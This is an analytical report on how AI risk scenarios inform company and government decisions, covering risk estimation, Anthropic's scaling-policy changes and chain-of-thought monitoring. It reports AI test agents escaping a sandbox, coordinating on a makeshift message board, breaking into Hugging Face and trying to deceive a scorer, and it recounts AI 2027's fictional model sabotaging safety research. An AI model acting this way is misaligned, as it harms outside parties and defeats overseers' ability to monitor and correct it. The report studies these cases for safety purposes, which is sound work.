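Touzet and colleagues give several reasons for estimating probabilities where possible. Numbers make it easier to compare pathways with one another and with the benefits of a technology. They can show at which step AI adds most to the risk, and so where a safeguard would be most valuable. Analysts can also attach confidence levels to their estimates and check the estimates against incidents and experiments. The ability to check them seems the strongest reason, since a rule such as minimax regret produces no forecast that later evidence could correct.

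Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, and that an estimate is only as good as its assumptions. They don't claim that numerical methods are more accurate than the alternatives. The five fields they looked at (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) all combine fixed requirements for outcomes they treat as unacceptable with probability estimates for other risks.

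They recommend the same mixture for AI, but note that developers understand current systems too poorly to guarantee how those systems will behave. Developers can more easily guarantee their own conduct. A developer can't prove that a model will never help an attacker, but it can commit to not releasing the model. A rule against a particular decision may therefore be the closest that AI companies can currently come to a fixed requirement.

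Others object to expressing ignorance as a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes two further quantities. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one side has a star, so your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. For an AI catastrophe, the corresponding quantities come from three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I).

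Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

In one study Lohn cites, a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent, and a concerned group put it at 25 percent, which is 250 times higher. He shows that the two groups could in principle have the same belief:

| Group | C (belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
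| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

On these numbers, the groups find the case for catastrophe equally weak and disagree only about how strong the case against it is. Lohn doesn't think they meant this. Their stated reasons suggest that the concerned group had more belief in catastrophe and the sceptics were more certain that it would not happen. But nobody asked them the questions that would have settled it, and he recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side as well as what probability they assign.

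How experts assign the belief they don't place on a catastrophe can greatly change the result when analysts combine their assessments. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. Their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32 percent if they assign the rest to ignorance, but 3 or 4 percent, depending on the formula, if they assign it to certainty that no catastrophe will occur. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of formula can produce strange results and that experts may be no better at estimating belief than probability.

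Separating belief from plausibility doesn't settle what a company should do either. Suppose the company's belief in hidden misalignment is 2 percent and the plausibility is 60 percent. If it reads these as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, which Lohn says is not always valid, the range runs from below the 6 percent limit to above the 27 percent limit. The company knows that it has too little information to reach an answer, and that tests for misalignment would be worth paying for. If it has to decide before the results arrive, it still has to choose how cautious to be.

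### The precautionary argument

One answer is to be very cautious whenever a mistake could be catastrophic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument about when to prepare for AGI. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments prepare now and AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have spent money early on technical staff, evaluation and monitoring, which will still be useful. Preparing too little therefore seems worse than preparing too much.

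Sarma and colleagues also give the case against relying too heavily on this argument. Money spent on speculative dangers is unavailable for present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, concentrate power by discouraging open-source development, and hamper defensive uses of AI. People easily overlook the loss of research that never takes place, because it leaves no trace. If a small chance of catastrophe justifies one safety measure, it can also justify the next, and the argument sets no limit.

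The precautionary argument works best for preparations that require few resources. It is less convincing as a reason not to deploy a model, because caution would lead someone worried about hidden misalignment to wait but someone worried about a careless rival to deploy.

Sarma and colleagues suggest looking for actions that are valuable in many scenarios. For governments, these include building technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. They think strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, so anyone who proposes them should state that assumption and say what evidence would change it. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to deploy or wait, since neither is best in every scenario.

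The disadvantage of waiting may also be open to change. Minimax rules treat the world as an opponent with no plans, but a rival reacts to what others do. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. When Root adds shared dangers such as misalignment and misuse, conditions for cooperation can emerge.

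In the deployment example, suppose an agreement with the rival reduced the loss of waiting during a race from 40 to 10. Waiting would then have the lower expected loss whenever the chance of hidden misalignment was above about 6 percent, no matter how likely a race was. For a company or government in that position, failing to seek such an agreement would be a candidate decision to avoid.

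## What AI companies and governments do with scenarios

A recommendation against a decision has no effect until someone with authority over that decision adopts it. AI companies have tried to adopt such recommendations through if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take certain measures if its models reach a certain dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues explain that this kind of commitment fixes who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. The company needs a reliable way to tell whether its models have reached the capability, but it doesn't need an agreed probability that they will.

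### Thresholds and the pathways behind them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four capability thresholds, each based on a short description of a pathway to catastrophe.

| The model can | Pathway | What the developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | An individual or small team gets past the safeguards or steals the model | Neither use nor theft of the model makes such people much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
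| replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | A well-funded team uses the model instead of recruiting a leading specialist | The same, for much more capable attackers |
| commit sabotage in settings where people rely on it heavily | A model inside an AI company manipulates the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety | The model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
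| automate or dramatically speed up AI research | AI progress accelerates until the other threats develop very quickly | Users, thieves, malicious insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

These pathways are much less detailed than a fault tree, but some of the measures follow from them. For example, the third pathway involves a model tampering with its successors, so Anthropic suggests code review and limits on what models can access inside the company. Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls that each future capability level would require. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid and asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. An argument can cover a pathway nobody listed, but Anthropic accepts that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a strong argument.

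In May 2025, Anthropic changed ASL-3, its security standard at the time, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The decision depended on the pathway in its biological weapons scenario, which required many people to have an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards in general, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The reasoning is sound if the harm does need many users. In the invented example earlier, a single thief was enough, and an analyst who had included that pathway would have kept the protection.

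OpenAI's framework also uses thresholds. The system card for its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini lists three categories that the company tracked: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any category.

Touzet and colleagues, who cite documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, found that published risk estimates mostly measured what models can do. A capability score is one input to a risk model, and it leaves out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and what has to happen between the AI's answer and the harm. When a company bases a release decision on such a score, the only link between the decision and a scenario is the assumption that the capability is the step that matters.

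Companies make many important decisions before release. Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent agreed that companies trying to build AGI should assess risks before deployment, and 94 percent agreed that they should do so before training.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

Developers must decide during training whether to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Many current models produce a long chain of thought, a written record of intermediate steps, before they answer. Developers can read it, or have another model read it, for signs of misbehaviour.

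Suppose a model in training writes that it will fake a test result, and then does so. A grader, a language model that scores the attempt, reads the plan and gives a low score. The model can avoid the penalty next time by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. If it learns to leave out the plan, its written reasoning becomes less informative, and the company may then deploy a model with a harmful tendency that its monitors would otherwise have noticed.

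The harm in this scenario occurs only if the model has a harmful tendency, its written reasoning no longer reveals that tendency, and the company's other checks fail. A developer can remove one cause of the second condition by keeping the reasoning away from its graders. Other causes remain; for example, a model might learn to do more of its thinking without writing it down.

OpenAI aims to avoid grading its models' chains of thought, but graders accidentally had access to them in some of the training of recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI investigated and presented evidence that the chains of thought had remained useful for monitoring. Redwood, an AI safety research group that discussed the case with OpenAI staff, mostly agreed with the analysis.

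This is some evidence against the strongest version of the scenario, in which any exposure ruins the reasoning. OpenAI still expects that enough training of this kind would make reasoning less informative, so it kept its policy and began working on internal processes to prevent further accidents. The scenario has therefore shaped a real decision, although the company accidentally took the forbidden action. An analyst who recommends a prohibition should also ask how to prevent accidental violations.

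OpenAI has released datasets and code for measuring how much a model's reasoning reveals, and has added results to the system cards of several older models. Other developers could run the same tests to see whether a change in training has made their own models harder to monitor.

The restriction has drawbacks because the reasoning is useful for training as well as monitoring. A grader given only the answer can't distinguish a sound method from a lucky guess, or penalise a harmful plan that the model wrote down but did not carry out. Developers may have to leave a fault they can see, or correct it through the model's actions, which takes longer. The restriction helps only if a model would otherwise hide something, while a company under pressure from rivals will notice the drawbacks every day.

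The restriction seems worth its drawbacks even though the evidence for the scenario is mixed. If training has made its models' reasoning misleading, a company may see fewer signs of misbehaviour and conclude that the models have improved.

### Anthropic's change of pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a much broader rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The original 2023 version explicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

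Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the recommendations if other companies don't.

In this case, a scenario led a company to remove a restriction. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. This is the careless-rival pathway from the earlier examples. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

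Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two cases. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
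| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can make such an argument | Yes, until it matches their reduction of risk |
| One is close and careless, or the evidence is unclear | No, but it may choose to |

Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which case applies, so the last row could cover most situations. In the invented example of early use, waiting became the worse choice once the chance of a careless rival causing the harm passed a threshold. Under its rule, Anthropic in effect assumes that this chance is too high to require waiting unless there is good evidence that it is low.

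Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first. He also reports a worry that other companies will see no reason to make a commitment that Anthropic can't. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* shares the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse, but says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. It also welcomes the detailed risk reports that the new policy requires, while noting that these still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

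Others question how firm the old pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions of the policy also said that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

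The dispute was still going on in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for abandoning the commitment, among other things. Calvin also complained that a separate framework the company uses for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money or slowed it down, including a delay to its Mythos model.

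Amodei's list is relevant because a company can hold back without having promised to. Anthropic's new policy requires two delays, only one of which is conditional on rivals' verifiable measures, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Mengesha and colleagues therefore overstate the condition when they write that it applies to any slowdown. However, other developers and governments can't plan around a delay that depends on Anthropic's judgement at the time. The old pledge would have been most valuable when a careless competitor was close behind and Anthropic had a lot to lose by stopping, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop in that case.

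### The automated research threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's fourth threshold, which concerns the automation of AI research. Either of two conditions is enough to meet it. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, at double the previous rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the rate, as much as in two normal years.

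Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, and writes that it has proven difficult to put into practice. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress steady. The threshold is meant to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and steady progress is not good evidence of that. Even so, outsiders can't easily rely on a threshold that the company revises as it gets closer to reaching it.

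People also disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the early-warning threshold. On 5 November, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on confidential data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The evidence is hard for others to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

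Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced its decision in a stock-market filing on 10 November. The company based the decision on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both assessments can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

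On 30 November, Amodei announced two measures against the scenario behind the threshold, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on safeguards. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

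The waiting period turns a scenario almost directly into a decision to avoid, which is using a new model immediately to build the next one. A fixed 14-day wait has more effect as development speeds up. It would add about 12 percent to a 120-day interval between models, but nearly 50 percent to a 30-day interval. However fast development became, the wait would limit it to about 26 generations a year. But 14 days is far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, and a company would need to use the time well. If serious problems take a month to find, the company would miss most of them in two weeks.

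*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards laws that would apply to every frontier developer. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He uses one scenario to justify slowing down. Another, in which development stops and authoritarian states build powerful AI first, is part of his case that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

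### Legal duties to model risk

Governments can turn some of these choices into duties. Touzet and colleagues note that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to model systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, but the Code helps companies meet EU AI Act duties that the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. The process applies to models released to others, and covers models used inside the company only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. Pathways that begin with internal use, like the one in the invented example, could therefore fall outside it.

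Before a risk model can lead to a decision, somebody has to set the level of risk at which a developer must stop. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which regulators require developers to build scenario-based models and independent experts audit them. Regulators then compare the results with limits set in advance before they certify an AI model for deployment. Developers would estimate the risk but would not decide how much of it the public should accept. The arrangement would also need estimates accurate enough to compare with a limit, and nobody has those yet for many AI pathways.

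The thresholds that companies set mostly trigger measures by those same companies. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments have not planned their own measures in the same detail. California law has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York law will from January 2027. Both laws depend on the recipient of a report being able to work out what happened and contain it.

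### What the UK's assessment leaves out

The assessment behind the UK risk register looks only two years ahead and leaves out risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Mengesha and colleagues criticise these limits, which exclude many AI scenarios before anyone considers what to do about them.

For AI, the time limit probably excludes more than the likelihood limit does. A catastrophe with a 0.1 percent chance of happening over the next 75 years has an average likelihood of about 1 in 75,000 a year, which is just high enough to qualify. The Delphi panel described earlier gave some kinds of catastrophic harm a chance of 10 to 20 percent over five years, which is thousands of times higher than the limit, although its definition of catastrophe was broad. But a scenario that everyone expects in four years falls outside the two-year limit. Some preparations take longer than two years,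 so by the time such a scenario qualifies, it may be too late to complete them.

The assessment also treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term influence on other dangers, rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency. This suits the gradual harms that fault trees handle badly, but not a case such as a model copying itself from a company's computers to rented ones, where officials would have hours or days to respond.

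Elsewhere, the UK government's science office published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, with five possible worlds. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it concentrates on describing those worlds rather than on what the state would have to do in them. The UK therefore leaves many AI scenarios out of the process that leads to action and covers them in one that does not.

A third process, the National Capabilities Assessment, could connect the two. It tests how well the government could respond to emergencies, and in 2026 it covered 23 capabilities. Officials can use a scenario in such a test without deciding how likely it is. For the model that copies itself, they would ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers would be needed to shut down the rented computers. If no agency is responsible, the government can correct that now. Mengesha and colleagues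 found no body in charge of working out what AI emergencies would require across departments. They suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which would cost little.

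## How earlier scenarios compare with what happened

Companies and governments that act on scenarios can judge how far to trust them by looking at how earlier ones turned out, but it isn't obvious what should count as success. A scenario can match later events. It can also get the events wrong but identify the decision that led to the harm, or get both wrong and still lead people to prepare in a useful way.

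When scenarios are used to find decisions to avoid, correctly identifying the harmful decision matters most. If someone had predicted the power-grid failure described earlier but named the wrong country and year, the warning against releasing the model without safeguards would still have been useful.

A scenario can look like a failed prediction when people heed its warning. If a developer withholds a model because a scenario warned of an attack on the power grid, and the grid stays up, that outcome doesn't show whether the decision prevented an attack or the danger never existed. Conditional claims are easier to evaluate. "If a developer releases such a model without safeguards, attackers will adapt it within a year" can be checked against cases where developers did this. An official also can't tell from a bare probability whether any action would change it, which is why Sarma and colleagues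 recommend conditional forecasts.

Forecast dates are easy to check once they pass, but they have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Nobody can yet grade forecasts of when AGI will arrive, so the evidence on forecast accuracy comes from smaller claims.

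### The 2016 superintelligence model

In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, one of the two main routes to a self-improving "seed" AI was emulating a whole human brain, which nobody has achieved. Companies instead went on to build language models, which learn from large amounts of text and then from practice at tasks.

The closest match to language models in the tree is Barrett and Baum's "self-improvement specialist", an AI that is worse than people at most things but good at coding and AI research. Language models became good at coding early, but they fit the rest of the description poorly because they also have some knowledge of almost every subject.

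Language models fit under the tree's "other" branches, so their arrival doesn't refute the tree. This is little evidence for the tree, though, because any design would fit there. These branches kept the conditions about containment and safe goals relevant, but readers couldn't have used them to identify the choices that came with language models, such as whether to sell access to a model or publish its weights.

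The tree also has a larger omission that no "other" branch could cover. Barrett and Baum deliberately limited the model to superintelligence, though they acknowledge that other AI scenarios may also do great harm. The model therefore leaves out a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack, or a weaker AI system that breaks into another company's computers.

The model also divides work on safe goals into measures taken before and during takeoff. In practice, companies have trained, tested, released and retrained many versions of their AI systems. This has given them more chances to correct mistakes than a single launch would, but it has also required them to make more decisions that could be wrong.

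The part about containment matches later events more closely. Barrett and Baum list ways Bostrom thought a superintelligence might escape, including by reaching the outside world in a way its designers had not anticipated. AI agents did this at OpenAI in 2026, though they were far from superintelligent.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) contains many more claims that others could check. It was published in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending. Unlike most scenario writers, they aimed for predictive accuracy.

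By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 has goals that conflict with the company's. Researchers find worrying but inconclusive signs. For example, Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. In October, with a Chinese competitor two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

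In one ending, OpenBrain carries on and the government deploys the company's AI systems widely. Once the AI has enough robots that it no longer needs people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, and the separated copies contradict one another under questioning. The company then shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

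Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is the better choice, so continuing to use Agent-4 is a clear candidate for a decision to avoid. But the two endings don't show that avoiding it would be enough. The good ending also requires the president to shut down OpenBrain's American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and researchers to find a better training method within months. They admit in a footnote that this ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They don't recommend many of the other choices in it, and it leaves a small committee in control of a superintelligence.

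Some readers doubted that slowing down would work even that well. OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, so Agent-4 might notice and interfere with the plan to cut off its memory. One of the writers replied that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at company politics, and that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. If the readers are right, the decision to avoid is the earlier one to put Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity.

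### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

The writers' organisation graded the first year in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Some of the results were:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
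| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other top US companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would take about 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. The project moved this date to mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff.

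The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. The median for individual predictions was 84 percent, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, so the project averaged by category instead. This lowered the scenario's score, which is some reassurance that the project wasn't grading its own work generously.

One grade also depends on whether the prediction is the published graph or the model that the graph was supposed to show. The graph, which forecast the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, contained an error. Progress was at 66 percent of the graph's pace but 104 percent of the model's.

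Estimates of how much AI speeds up research were too high from the start. A trial by METR, published after the scenario, found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. In a reply to a critic on Second Thoughts, one of the writers said that the low grade mostly reflected this corrected starting point rather than slower growth since, and that it wasn't clear how best to handle such a correction.

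For the October 2027 decision, the error about competitors matters more than the error about pace. Slower progress would only delay the committee's choice, but if other American companies are only weeks behind, OpenBrain can't slow the field down by itself, and the vote matters much less. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, explores this situation with two competitors that are each one month behind.

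Critics also object to the amount of detail in *AI 2027*, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, agrees in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thinks it is still worth working through specific possibilities, including unlikely ones. This is a good defence of the scenario as a source of pathways, but a weaker one of it as a forecast, and many readers took the title as a date. The writers later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

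Supporters of scenario methods point to a 2021 scenario in which Daniel Kokotajlo correctly anticipated models that reason in writing, controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo expected the export controls in mid-2024 and AI's first win over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so his blog is not an independent source. One good scenario is also weak evidence unless we know how many others people wrote in 2021 and forgot.

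At least one critic has also made predictions that can be graded. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The first prediction already looks doubtful after the events of July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They turned an internal service for installing software into a message board and used weaknesses in it to reach the internet.

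METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. By then, they could produce the test answers by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate.

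Several parts of this had appeared in print years earlier.

| July 2026 | Earlier text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped through a service meant for something else | Barrett and Baum: an AI escapes by a route its designers had not anticipated | The escaping AI was a superintelligence |
| Agents on separate tasks worked together to break into networks | Barrett and Baum: an AI takes over networked systems and coordinates copies of itself | The copies were on a path to superintelligence |
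| Agents tried to deceive the scorer | Kokotajlo and colleagues: training rewards an AI for looking good to those who grade it | The AI was hiding long-term goals |

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that a model could hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection. OpenAI's real agents carried out a serious break-in six months before that date, although accounts of the attack don't describe them trying to survive on their own. The scenario was less accurate about motive. Its Agent-4 stays in its data centre because it can gain more influence by appearing trustworthy, while OpenAI's agents broke out in pursuit of a test score. Their behaviour is closer to a much older example that OpenAI mentions, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

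The scenario also assumed a more attentive company than OpenAI was. OpenBrain's researchers discover the problem themselves and argue about it for weeks. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Forlini reports that between those dates OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

### The decisions behind the break-in

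The reports point to several decisions by OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says one team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Their staff repaired the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

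OpenAI was also running the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the safeguards on those products would have detected the incident as unsafe. A test of hacking ability can't measure much if the model refuses to hack, but OpenAI could have switched off the refusals and kept the monitoring. Detection would have prevented the break-in only if somebody had stopped the agents in time.

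The tasks and the training also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 percent), and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had very large budgets for reasoning and rarely gave up. In an earlier training run, the main model had increasingly probed its surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training had reinforced this.

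Resuming the tests before finding out what the agents had been doing looks like the clearest decision to avoid. Without the restart, these agents could not have carried out this attack. Removing the unsolved tasks would probably have made an attack less likely, but the model would still have tended to cheat. The restart resembles the choice in *AI 2027* to keep using a system after ambiguous warnings. In the scenario, however, OpenBrain's committee knows about the warnings, while the people responsible at OpenAI did not know about a crucial one. A rule against continuing after a warning would not have helped them unless someone had also been required to pass the warning on.

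The evidence about these decisions comes mostly from OpenAI. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review doesn't cover what happened in May or the response on 5 July. Forlini also notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions might show whether the agents had any acceptable way to report that a task was impossible.

### The influenza plan

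A scenario can be roughly right about an event and still fail as a guide to action. Britain's influenza plans described an event roughly like COVID-19 but did not account for infection by people without symptoms.

Whether isolating people with symptoms stops an outbreak depends partly on how many infections come from people without symptoms. As a hypothetical example, suppose each infected person would infect three others without isolation, and everyone who develops symptoms isolates immediately. If 10 percent of infections come from people without symptoms, each case leads to 0.3 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If half do, each case leads to 1.5 and the outbreak grows. A register would list both scenarios as a severe pandemic, even though the same policy works in only one of them.

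Mengesha and colleagues write that the omission made the response ineffective, though this may attribute too much to one cause. They also cite an official review that recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks depend on one another. A wider range helps only if the scenarios vary the properties on which the response depends. Ten influenza scenarios with different death rates would all have had the same omission. OpenAI's tests had a comparable weakness because their design relied on the agents being unable to communicate. A planner could have found this weakness by asking what would happen if the agents could communicate.

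### Forecasts that change what they predict

Officials and AI developers read scenarios about AI, and their reactions can make the scenarios more or less likely to come true. According to Rodriguez and Cox, *AI 2027* has had millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance. Some may worry about Agent-4 and support slowing down, while others may notice mainly that China is two months behind in the scenario and want to speed up. The writers say they hope the events don't happen and deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they can't control which lesson readers take from it.

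The *AI 2027* team has since argued openly for a different outcome. Its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a July 2026 call for such an agreement and quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, describing the current course as "really scary". If governments followed this advice, *AI 2027* would be wrong by more than a decade, which its writers would welcome.

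AI systems may also be affected by what people write about them. A language model first learns to predict text by many kinds of author, and is later trained to write as a helpful assistant. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that this is why ideas from science fiction seem to turn up in the behaviour of real AI systems. If so, a widely copied story about an AI that deceives its developers could make such behaviour slightly more likely in models trained on it. Researchers can test this by training otherwise identical models with and without such stories. They would also have to check whether any difference remains after the later training.

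If the effect were large, developers could filter the stories out of their training data, which would be a much smaller loss than ending the publication of scenarios. Filtering wouldn't help when an agent looks something up while working, though. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents read the published paper and code for the test they were taking. They concluded that the scorer would check how they had found each answer, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for that reason. OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

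## Biases and assumptions that predictors share

When one planner overlooks a pathway, a colleague may notice it, but this is much less likely if whatever caused the oversight also affects the colleague. This tendency of predictors to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions is called correlated error.

Some correlated errors come from biases that affect most people, including experts. Others come from assumptions that most members of a group share, often without stating them, and that shape all their pathways. An analyst can escape a group's assumptions by asking people outside it, but those people will still have the common biases.

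### Missing branches in a fault tree

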